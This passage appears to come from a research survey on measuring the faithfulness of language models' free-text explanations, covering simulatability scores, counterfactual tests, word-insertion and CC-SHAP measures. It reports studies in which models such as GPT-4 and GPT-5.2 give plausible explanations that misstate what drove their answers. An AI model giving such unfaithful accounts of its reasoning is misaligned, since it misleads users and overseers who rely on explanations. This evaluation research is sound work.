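This is 1 if the explanation corrects the observer's prediction, −1 if it spoils a correct one, and 0 if it makes no difference. An item counts as leaking if the observer can predict ŷᵢ from eᵢ alone. With n₁ leaking items and n₀ other items, the score is

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ gᵢ, summed over the leaking items,

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ gᵢ, summed over the other items,

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

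Both groups have the same weight, however many items they contain. Here is an invented example with 100 items:

| Items | Number | Right with explanation | Right without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 76 | 68 | +10 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 9 | 11 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 85 | 79 | +6 points |

The explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 10 points where they give away the answer and lower it by 10 points elsewhere. LAS is the average of these two effects, which is 0. The raw gain of 6 points therefore makes the explanations look more useful than they are.

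The correction is only partial, however. In the leaking group, the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, so it is nearly always right when it also has the input. LAS₁ therefore mostly measures how often the observer fails to predict the answer without the explanation. For a CoS-E question about where John found his old water hose, a model generated the explanation "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". The T5 observer predicted the model's answer only when it had this explanation, so the item scored +1, although the explanation is false and contains the answer.

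The division into two groups is also crude. An observer choosing among three labels will guess right a third of the time from an uninformative explanation, and those items count as leaking. Hase and colleagues tested finer divisions by sorting items into as many as 100 groups by the probability the observer assigned to the model's answer. The scores typically changed by less than a point.

### What the T5 models scored

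Hase and colleagues used T5 with 220 million parameters for both the explaining models and the observer. They used version 1.0 of CoS-E and, to save computing time, only 10% of the SNLI training data. The observer learned to predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones. During training, the researchers randomly hid either the input or the explanation, because otherwise the observer relied too much on the explanations and did badly without them.

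The table gives LAS with its 95% confidence interval, followed by the observer's plain accuracy given both the input and the explanation. For human explanations, the observer predicted the label the human was explaining. In the design names, MT means one model does both jobs, and ST marks a serial system. RA explanations depend on an answer, and RE explanations depend only on the input.

| Source of explanations | SNLI: LAS | CoS-E: LAS | SNLI: accuracy | CoS-E: accuracy |
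|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 98.36 | 90.11 |
| MT-RE | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 93.72 | 81.05 |
| MT-RA | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 99.97 | 92.31 |
| ST-RE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 93.87 | 82.21 |
| ST-RA | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 99.84 | 88.53 |

MT-RA, the usual design for a self-rationalizing model, answers and then explains. Its explanations are better than the human ones on both datasets when measured by plain accuracy, but by LAS they are only about as good as the human ones on SNLI and give no detectable help on CoS-E.

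Even the SNLI result is uncertain. When almost every explanation leaks, half of the score depends on the few that don't, so the interval is wide. On the SNLI validation set, MT-RA scored 2.70 ± 8.59, so the explanations could have been quite helpful or somewhat harmful.

MT-RE scores worst because its explanations don't depend on the label it predicted. When they don't leak that label, they tend to mislead the observer, for example by supporting a different label. ST-RA, which writes an explanation for every possible answer, comes closest to the human scores overall.

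On both datasets, the RA designs score higher than their RE counterparts. This is consistent with faithful explanations, but we would also expect it from invented ones. An explanation written to support a known answer will usually help a reader guess that answer, whether or not its argument played any part in the model's choice.

The scores also vary between training runs. With two other random seeds, MT-RA's score on CoS-E was 0.32 and 6.33, up from −1.31, and MT-RE's score on SNLI was −5.55 and −4.66, up from −15.83. Using RoBERTa as the observer instead of T5 lowered the score of the human SNLI explanations from 4.31 to −1.09, with an interval of ±2.69. The explanations were the same in both cases, so LAS depends partly on the observer.

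### Comparison with people

To test whether T5 was a reasonable substitute for a human observer, three of the researchers did the same task for 600 items. They made three predictions per item, from the input, from the explanation and from both, for a total of 1,800 responses. They agreed with T5 about whether the explanation leaked in 468 of the 600 cases. Their rank correlation with T5 was 0.53 for leakage but only 0.29 for the explanation's effect on each item.

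Much of the disagreement came from items on which T5 needed the explanation to predict the answer and people did not. T5 gave 159 items a score of +1, and the researchers gave 104 of those a 0, often because they could already predict the answer from the input. People were also better than T5 at predicting human answers but worse at predicting the answers of T5 models. A high LAS from a T5 observer may therefore overstate how much the explanations would help a person.

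Hase and colleagues then asked crowd workers to rate explanations of 200 items from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 5, based on the question "Does this explanation tell me why they picked their answer?" The workers saw explanations from all four designs and from humans, without knowing which was which. They were instructed to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer.

The ratings did not follow LAS. Their best predictor was whether the T5 observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone. On SNLI, explanations that leaked the answer had an average rating of 3.21, compared with 3.02 for the others. On CoS-E, the averages were 2.58 and 2.44. These differences are small, and they may arise partly because good arguments give away the answer. But they mean that a high rating is weak evidence that an explanation contains any information beyond the answer.

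### A useful explanation can be false

If the observer had guessed neutral from the two sentences alone, the invented explanation about the guitar would score +1 whether the model relied on the word "sleeping", as it does here, or really compared the sentences.

The T5 models answered about 88% of the SNLI items correctly, so an observer can usually predict a model's answer by working out the correct label. Any good argument for that label will help, and the training data consist of such arguments. An invented reason can therefore improve the observer's predictions without describing how the model reached its answer.

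A faithful explanation can also fail to help an observer predict the model. "The second sentence has the word 'sleeping' in it" would puzzle a person who didn't know how the model responds to that word. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the more extreme example of a complete list of a model's weights, which is perfectly faithful but which no person could use to predict an answer.

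### Predicting the answer to a new question

Chen and colleagues proposed a harder test called counterfactual simulatability. The observer reads a model's answer to one question and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Even if the explanation leaks the original answer, the observer must still work out the new one.

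This could reveal the model that relies on the word "sleeping". If the hypothesis becomes "A man is taking a nap", a reader of the guitar explanation would still expect contradiction, but the model may well give a different label.

OpenAI's GPT-4 failed in a similar way. It answered that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. This explanation was reasonable and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, which GPT-4 answered would not be hard to find.

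Chen and colleagues generated related questions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, using ordinary knowledge for anything the explanation left out. If C* is the set of new questions for which it did, h(x′) the answer the observer expected and o(x′) the model's actual answer, then

precision = (1/|C*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)], summed over the questions x′ in C*.

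They also measured generality, which is higher when an explanation applies to a more varied set of questions. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork". Generality had almost no correlation with precision, so an explanation that covers many cases may still be wrong about them.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it explained before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterward. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 77.3% and 76.8%. The order made no clear difference on this task or on a second one about which of two replies people would prefer.

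As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. So the measure can detect an explanation that supports an answer the model did not choose. A precision of 80% is harder to judge, because the researchers did not measure how well observers would do without the explanations. On yes-or-no questions, guessing gives 50%.

Chen and colleagues' most relevant result for models that imitate people is that the plausibility of explanations had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). Annotators rated plausibility by how factually correct and coherent the explanations were. Noise in the ratings cannot fully explain the low correlation, since the correlation between different annotators' ratings was 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to write explanations people approve of may not make it more predictable.

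Counterfactual simulatability doesn't fully test faithfulness. If an explanation names a feature that usually occurs with the real cause, an observer would predict most new answers correctly even though the explanation is unfaithful. An observer can also predict wrongly from a faithful explanation. For example, a model's explanation may be that omnivores can use chopsticks. If the model lacks the information that pigs are omnivores, it may answer that pigs can't use chopsticks, which is consistent with its explanation.

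### Evidence from general-purpose models in 2026

More recent studies prompt general-purpose models to explain their answers. These models were trained on far more text, and more kinds of text, than e-SNLI or CoS-E contains, and usually also on instructions and human preferences. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about models trained to imitate crowd workers' explanations.

The most favorable results come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on short descriptions of people. In one task, a model read a patient's age, symptoms and test results and judged whether the patient had heart disease. Five models served as observers and predicted its answer for another patient who differed in at most two features. This patient came from the same dataset, so the researchers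 didn't have to invent unnatural changes. The observers always saw the original answer, with or without the explanation.

If A is the observers' accuracy with explanations and B their accuracy without them, the measure is

normalized simulatability gain = (A − B) / (1 − B).

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in an observer's accuracy that is achieved with the explanations. For GPT-5.2, the observer's accuracy at predicting the model rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.50 points, or about 35%. All 18 models had positive gains, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%.

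Part of this gain may have little to do with the reasons the explanations give. Without explanations, the observers wrongly predicted that the model would change its answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it did not. The explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%, but an explanation that merely made the original answer look well supported could have the same effect. The two most accurate observers also gained only about 5 points from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

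Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across the five families, the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger with a model's own explanations. The researchers see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide.

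In this comparison, about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the original model's computation. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from information about the task, or about how models in general tend to answer. Only the remaining tenth or so could be evidence of faithfulness.

For the models listed, between about 6% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could drive straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. These percentages are only a rough measure of how often explanations deceive observers, because they include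 cases that the observers would also have got wrong without an explanation.

Chance explains some of the failed predictions, but not most of them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is not definitive evidence. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well a perfect observer could do by always predicting the model's most common answer. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the limit was a gain of 77.8%, while the measured gain was 35.6%.

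### Reasoning, highlighted sentences and later explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared models' own explanations with statements about which parts of the input had mattered. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one passage. To find the important parts of a passage, they altered it piece by piece and measured the effect on the answer. They then put the result into a template sentence, for example that the model mainly relied on a particular sentence in the passage. GPT-5-mini acted as the observer.

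The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of explanation raised the share of answers that the observer predicted exactly:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

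The explanations written after the answer, which most resemble those of a standard self-rationalizing model, helped observers much less than a mechanical report of the most important sentence. Fluent wording did not help either, as the gains were only 1.7 to 2.4 points when another model rewrote the reports in smoother prose.

Hong and Roth conclude that most of the large gains from reasoning come from information about the task. When the observer used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. In one of their examples, the new question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes a statement that the passage doesn't mention that office, which comes close to leaking the answer.

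The advantage of reasoning over explanations may also depend on the task. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models' short explanations to the user helped observers more than their much longer reasoning did.

### Do the explanations help people?

All of these gains were measured with language models as the observers. An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), also tested 28 people. It altered questions from StrategyQA in several ways, such as replacing a word with a related one, changing "all" to "some", or reversing an assumption behind the question. The participants predicted GPT-4's answers to the altered questions, first without its explanation of its answer to the original question and then with it.

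The explanations raised people's accuracy at predicting the model only from 61.4% to 63.4%, over 700 questions. Such a small difference may well be due to chance. Their average confidence in their predictions rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The participants' comments suggest that the explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, and hurt when a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and drew the wrong conclusion about how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

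In the same study, language models acting as observers gained far more from the explanations, about 15 points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. An explanation's benefit to a model is therefore weak evidence that it would help a person. Hong and Roth state that an explanation can make a model easier to predict without being a faithful account of its decision.

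### Explaining unexpected behavior

The questions in these studies have short answers and fairly obvious candidate reasons. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for strange behavior in responses to real users' prompts. For example, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model misdescribed the output of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function had two parameters called "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the highest value the function could return. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts.

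They collected many cases of this kind and asked observers to predict whether a particular edit would change the behavior. Explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, did not help any of the five observers predict better than they could from the conversation alone, though the observers varied widely in ability. After the models were trained on explanations from such investigations, their explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones with confident claims that were often wrong.

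Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged self-knowledge by training models to predict the effects of edits directly. A model trained on its own behavior did no better than a different model trained on the same data. This conflicts with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, although the two tests differ in task and training.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may also explain why the original explanations helped in one study but not the other. A model that judges a patient from a short list of features can name a few likely reasons, and some will probably be relevant. The cause of an odd mistake in a long conversation is much harder to guess, so an explanation that only sounds reasonable is less likely to be correct.

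## Do the explanations mention what changed the answer?

Some tests ask an observer to predict what a model will do when the question changes. Researchers can also change the question themselves, run the model again and read its new explanation. If the answer changes, they know their change affected it and can check whether the explanation mentions what they changed. An earlier kind of test also changes the input, but to make a model contradict its own explanations.

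### Explanations that contradict each other

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, searched for such contradictions in the 2018 pipeline for e-SNLI. The search, published at a conference in 2020, keeps the premise fixed and looks for a new hypothesis:

1. The researchers train a reverse model, which reads a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis to go with them.
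2. They take the pipeline's explanation of a test item and generate statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its phrases into a template for another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. The reverse model turns each contradictory statement into a new hypothesis for the same premise.
4. The pipeline labels and explains the new pair. If its explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word, the search has found an inconsistency.

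In one premise, a man in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the pipeline predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the new hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search started from 9,824 test items and found 1,044 pairs of inconsistent explanations, 540 of them distinct. The researchers read 100 of the distinct pairs and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. They estimated that about 443 distinct pairs came from realistic inputs, a success rate of 4.51%. The search would probably have found more if it had allowed inexact matches and varied the premise. The researchers also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none, so a user could easily miss them.

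An inconsistency shows that something is wrong with a decision or an explanation, but not which. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that looks at a photo of a dog. It answers yes when asked whether the photo shows an animal, and gives as its explanation that there is a dog. It then answers no when asked whether the photo shows a husky, and explains that there is no dog. The model may have recognized the dog when processing the first question but not the second, in which case both explanations are faithful and the mistake is in the second decision. Or it may have based one of its answers on something else, in which case the explanation for that answer is unfaithful.

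For the snowboarding pair, the pipeline's answering network saw only the explanation, so the false sentence in it must have produced the wrong label. But this doesn't show why the explaining network wrote that sentence.

*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) made the search faster and broader. It generated contradictions using a database of everyday facts, for example by replacing a word with its antonym. On the 220-million-parameter version of WT5, this search found inconsistencies for 12.88% of e-SNLI test items in 40 minutes, while the older method had found them for 2.19% in ten days. Given the premise that a man is riding his dirt bike and the hypotheses "A man is on a motorbike" and "The man is riding a motorbike", the model explained one answer with "A dirt bike is a motorbike" and the other with "A dirt bike is not a motorbike".

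The inconsistency rate was 3.13% for NILE on e-SNLI, and 0.95% for WT5 and 0.42% for CAGE on CoS-E. The CoS-E rates are hard to compare with the others because the researchers changed only the two wrong answer choices, not the question. Models with higher-rated explanations were not always more consistent. On CoS-E, people rated WT5's explanations higher than CAGE's, but WT5 had more inconsistencies. On e-SNLI, NILE had both the higher rating and the lower inconsistency rate.

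### Inserting words that change the answer

In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues designed a more direct test of faithfulness. They trained T5 models with 220 million parameters in the four designs that Hase and colleagues had compared. They inserted words into each test input and looked for cases where the answer changed. The explanation of the new answer failed the test if it contained none of the inserted words.

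A second T5 model, the editor, generated some of the insertions. The researchers trained it to restore one to three consecutive hidden tokens of an input, given the label that the tested model had predicted. At test time, they gave the editor a different label and used it to fill gaps at four random positions, with four candidate insertions for each. For comparison, they also inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, again with four candidates at each of four positions.

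In one item, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in an orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model's answer was neutral, with the explanation "Not all men are tall." Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit is black. But the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person," is false and doesn't mention "blue".

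The table gives the results for random and learned insertions combined, as ranges across the four designs:

| Dataset | Items whose answer changed | Failures among those items | Failures among all test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last two columns give the share of explanations that omit the inserted words, but out of different totals. For the model that answers and then explains (MT-RA), at least one insertion changed the answer on 63.84% of e-SNLI items. The explanation left out the inserted words in 48.63% of those cases, which is 31.05% of all items. The other 69% did not all pass the test. For about 36% of all items, the search found no insertion that changed the answer, so the test gives no information about them.

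Both shares depend on the search, so neither is an overall rate of unfaithfulness. An item counts as a failure if the search finds an insertion that changes the answer and is missing from the explanation. The combined search had up to 32 attempts per item, and Atanasova and colleagues note that more attempts could find more failures.

Random words changed fewer answers than the editor's words, but the explanations usually omitted them at a higher rate. For MT-RA on e-SNLI, when the inserted words changed the answer, the explanation omitted them 54.93% of the time for random words and 41.34% for the editor's. The researchers suspect this is because the random words are rare in the dataset. In one case, inserting "semi-formal" before "drummer" in a hypothesis about a guitarist and a drummer changed the model's answer from entailment to neutral. Its explanation was "Not all ragged costumes are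 disheveled." The model was trained to imitate annotators' explanations, few if any of which would have mentioned a semi-formal drummer.

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues' other test checks whether a model's stated reasons are enough to produce its original answer. They built a new input from the explanation and checked whether the model gave the same answer.

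For e-SNLI, the premise and hypothesis were rebuilt from the explanation, using the templates that most of the explanations follow. In one example, the premise describes many people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going in to work. The model answered neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The rebuilt premise was "People are talking", and the hypothesis was "They are having a chat". Given this pair, the model answered entailment and explained that the first sentence was a rephrasing of the second.

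For ComVE, the researchers replaced the sensible statement in each pair with the model's explanation. In one example, a model correctly chose a statement about giraffes over "Monkeys have long necks" and generated the explanation "Monkeys have short necks." When it then had to choose between the two statements about monkeys, it chose "Monkeys have long necks."

| Dataset | Items with a rebuilt input | Failures among all test items |
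|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 39–45% | 7.7–9.7% |
| ComVE | 100% | 22.7–40.3% |

The paper's text gives failure rates of up to 14% for e-SNLI, but the highest figure in its table is 9.7%. The e-SNLI rates are low partly because coverage was low. Among the items with a rebuilt input, 17% to 24% failed. The researchers could not find a rule for rebuilding CoS-E questions.

The e-SNLI items with a rebuilt input are not a random sample either, because the researchers kept an input only if both parts were sentences with a subject and a verb. An explanation like "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" yields just "eat" and "sleep", so this rule probably excludes many explanations of contradictions.

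A failure can also occur even when the explanation is faithful, because the rebuilt sentences are shorter and less detailed than the originals and the model may handle them badly. In the example about the chat, the premise gives no sign that the people are about to go to work, which is a good reason to answer neutral. The model may have used that reason and left it out of its explanation. The explanation would then be unfaithful, but we can't determine this from the rebuilt input alone.

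No design was consistently the most faithful across the two tests. When the researchers inserted words, MT-RA had the lowest share of failures on all three datasets. But when they rebuilt the input, it had the highest share on ComVE, at 40.3%, compared with 22.7% for the serial system that explains first (ST-RE). ST-RE had the highest share of failures on CoS-E with inserted words, at 59.04%. If writing the explanation first made it more faithful, we would expect designs that explain first to have a clearer advantage.

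### When does a missing word show that an explanation is unfaithful?

An inserted word can change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input. One e-SNLI premise describes two women having drinks at a bar, and the hypothesis is "Three women are at a bar." The model correctly answered contradiction, but when the editor added "together" before "at a bar", it answered entailment and explained, "Two women are three women." The word "together" seems to give no reason for this answer. The insertion may have disrupted the comparison of the numbers, in which case a faithful explanation might describe the bad comparison without mentioning the insertion.

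Atanasova and colleagues reply that the model changed its answer when the word appeared, so the explanation should still mention it. They also expect indirect effects to be rare, especially because they insert words instead of deleting them, but they leave this for future work. Their reply is convincing if an explanation should report whatever changed the answer, but less so if it only has to describe the reasoning that followed. They acknowledge that an explanation can omit the inserted word and still report other factors that contributed to the answer.

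The test also looks for the inserted words themselves, so it would wrongly fail an explanation that used a synonym. This seems to have had little effect on the results, since one of the researchers read 800 cases and found no paraphrases of the inserted words.

An explanation can also pass by containing the inserted word for no good reason, which is a more serious error. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could pass every time by copying the whole input into its explanation. The copy would always include the inserted word but would not show which words mattered. Longer explanations pass more easily for the same reason, even if the model doesn't copy everything.

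They also object to counting only changed answers. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can change the answer and so count as important. One that raises it from 1% to 49% has a much larger effect but does not count.

### The correlational test

To fix both problems, Siegel and colleagues measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. If x is the original input and x′ the input with the inserted word, the impact of the insertion is

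I = ½ Σ |p(y | x′) − p(y | x)|, summed over the possible labels y.

This is the total variation distance between the two sets of label probabilities. It is 0 if the insertion has no effect and 1 if it moves all the probability to other labels. Let M be 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. The score, called the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), is the ordinary correlation between I and M over many insertions:

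CCT = Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)² · Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)²],

where Ī and M̄ are the averages. A model that copies its input mentions every word, so its explanations carry no information about which words had an impact. The same is true of a model that never mentions an inserted word.

In one of the researchers' examples, the premise is that four horses pull a carriage, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. The model gave neutral a probability of 75.0% and contradiction 23.6%. After the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses" in the premise, neutral fell to 4.9% and contradiction rose to 94.4%. Entailment stayed at 0.1%, so the impact was ½ (0.701 + 0.708) ≈ 0.70. The model explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." This counts in the model's favor because the explanation mentions the inserted word, which had a large impact, even though joyous horses can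 be scrawny.

Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which had no training to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 20 items with human explanations for the model to imitate. The table shows the results for the largest model when it answered before explaining:

| Dataset | Changed answers whose explanation omits the inserted word | CCT |
|---|---|---|
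| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations models generate for ECQA look the most faithful by the older measure and the least faithful by the new one. They are long and often repeat much of the question, so they mention inserted words whether or not those words affect the answer. The human explanations in ECQA are also long, and Siegel and colleagues warn that the examples a model imitates may affect its score as much as the choice of model.

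Neither answering first nor explaining first scored consistently better. When the largest model explained first, its score fell to 0.304 on e-SNLI and 0.038 on ECQA but rose to 0.238 on ComVE.

The correlation favors short explanations when few insertions change the model's answer, as the same group reported a year later. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters. On ComVE, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of the largest Qwen2.5 model. When influential insertions are this rare, the correlation depends mostly on whether the explanations leave out the unimportant ones.

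Their alternative treats the explanation as a classifier that separates influential words from the rest. They asked each instruction-tuned model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they measured how often the explanations mentioned insertions that changed the answer, and how often they mentioned those that didn't. The score, F-AUROC, is the area under the curve through these points. It is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to impact and 1 if they match it perfectly. Larger models scored higher than smaller models from the same family.

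Siegel and colleagues also compared models that imitate human explanations with models trained to follow instructions. The imitation-trained models did better on e-SNLI, and the instruction-tuned models did better on ECQA. These results may only reflect explanation length, because the imitation-trained models wrote shorter explanations on e-SNLI and longer ones on ECQA.

These measures cover only a small part of what a model might rely on. The insertions are single adjectives and adverbs, so a model could raise its score by learning to mention such words when they matter while omitting everything else. The tests also miss redundant reasons. If a sentence already contains enough evidence for the answer, adding more will hardly change the probabilities, even if the model uses the new evidence.

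### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank would count all of these tests as measures of self-consistency, because the tests do not examine how the network computes the answer and the explanation. They add that a model can contradict itself even if it uses the same parameters for both.

Siegel and colleagues reply that an insertion does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If adding "joyous" changes the probabilities, the answer depends on that word in that context. A test can check, without looking inside the network, whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They add that internal tests can also mislead. One well-known method looked for a model's knowledge in its activations, but later work found that it often picked up unrelated features.

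The reply is right that these tests measure more than agreement between two outputs, because the experimenter changes a possible cause and observes its effect. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that write out an intermediate structure before deciding. A decision can agree with that structure even when the model took a shortcut from the input, so the researchers also change the structure and check whether the decision changes accordingly. But Parcalabescu and Frank are right that an insertion shows only that a word mattered, not how the model used it. The explanation about the joyous horses passes the test, though we don't know whether the model reasoned from joy to good condition.

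Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that needs no edits to the input. It uses Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the input tokens. To calculate a token's value, the researchers hide different sets of the other tokens and average how much adding this token changes the output's probability. They use a random sample of these sets because there are too many to try them all.

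They calculate these values for the answer and for each token of the explanation. If φⱼ is the value of input token j for one output token, its share of the total is

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.

Averaging the shares over the explanation's tokens gives one list of contributions for the explanation, and the same procedure gives one for the answer. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

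Take the invented model that relies on the word "sleeping", and suppose that only two words matter. "Guitar" and "sleeping" have shares of 0.1 and 0.9 for the label, and 0.5 each for the explanation. The score is

(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (√(0.1² + 0.9²) × √(0.5² + 0.5²)) ≈ 0.78.

So the made-up explanation scores lower than a perfect match but still fairly high. Like the earlier test of feature importance agreement, CC-SHAP compares which words mattered and cannot detect what the model did with them. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) addresses a similar problem in reasoning text. It finds the concepts that are active both when a model reasons and when it answers directly. Rather than only counting them, it removes them from the model's activations and measures how far the answer's probability falls.

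Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and the existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 items per task. CC-SHAP scores for explanations written after the answer were low. On e-SNLI they ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, and the Llama 2 and Mistral models scored higher after chat training than before it. Results from the other tests differed widely. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on e-SNLI, 65% of the items counted as faithful under one test and 1% under another. Some of this difference is expected, because some tests concern explanations written after the answer and others concern reasoning written before it.

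CC-SHAP agreed most often with the test that inserts words. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size, but Siegel and colleagues later reported a clear one. The later study could detect smaller differences because it used 20,000 insertions per dataset and many more models, but the two studies also measured different things.

### Which measures can be trusted?

Agreement between two measures doesn't show that either is right. A better check is to apply them to explanations whose faithfulness is already known. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a score for this purpose, called diagnosticity. If explanation u is more faithful than explanation v, the diagnosticity of a measure F is the probability that F also ranks u above v:

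D(F) = P(F(u) > F(v) | u is more faithful than v).

Zaman and Srivastava extended this to free-text explanations by altering what a model takes to be true, as in their example about the capital of France. Each item has one explanation that fits the altered fact and one that fits a different alteration. They tested Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 9 billion on four tasks. The table gives the diagnosticity of three measures for explanations written after the answer, with Qwen's figure first:

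| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Help to an observer | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Word insertion | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

The zeros come largely from the way the score handles ties. The faithful explanation must score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. The word insertion test gives each explanation only a pass or a fail, which makes ties likely. In the main experiments, the researchers also wrote both explanations in advance, so neither was likely to contain a random word inserted later. A score of 0.000 therefore means that the faithful explanation never scored higher than the unfaithful one, but it could come entirely from ties. The researchers also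 used only random insertions, so the result does not cover the learned editor of Atanasova and colleagues.

CC-SHAP rarely produces ties, and we would expect random numbers to score 0.5. On fact-checking, where the alterations to the models worked best, CC-SHAP scored only slightly above 0.5. On analogies, it scored 0.898 with one model but 0.345 with the other. The alterations for this task often failed. In more than half the cases, the altered model assigned a lower probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one.

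Zaman and Srivastava also tested measures for reasoning written before the answer. None was significantly better than chance for either model on the multi-step questions. The most reliable measure checks whether the answer stays the same when someone paraphrases the reasoning. It scored above 0.5 in all 8 comparisons, but the difference was significant in only 5.

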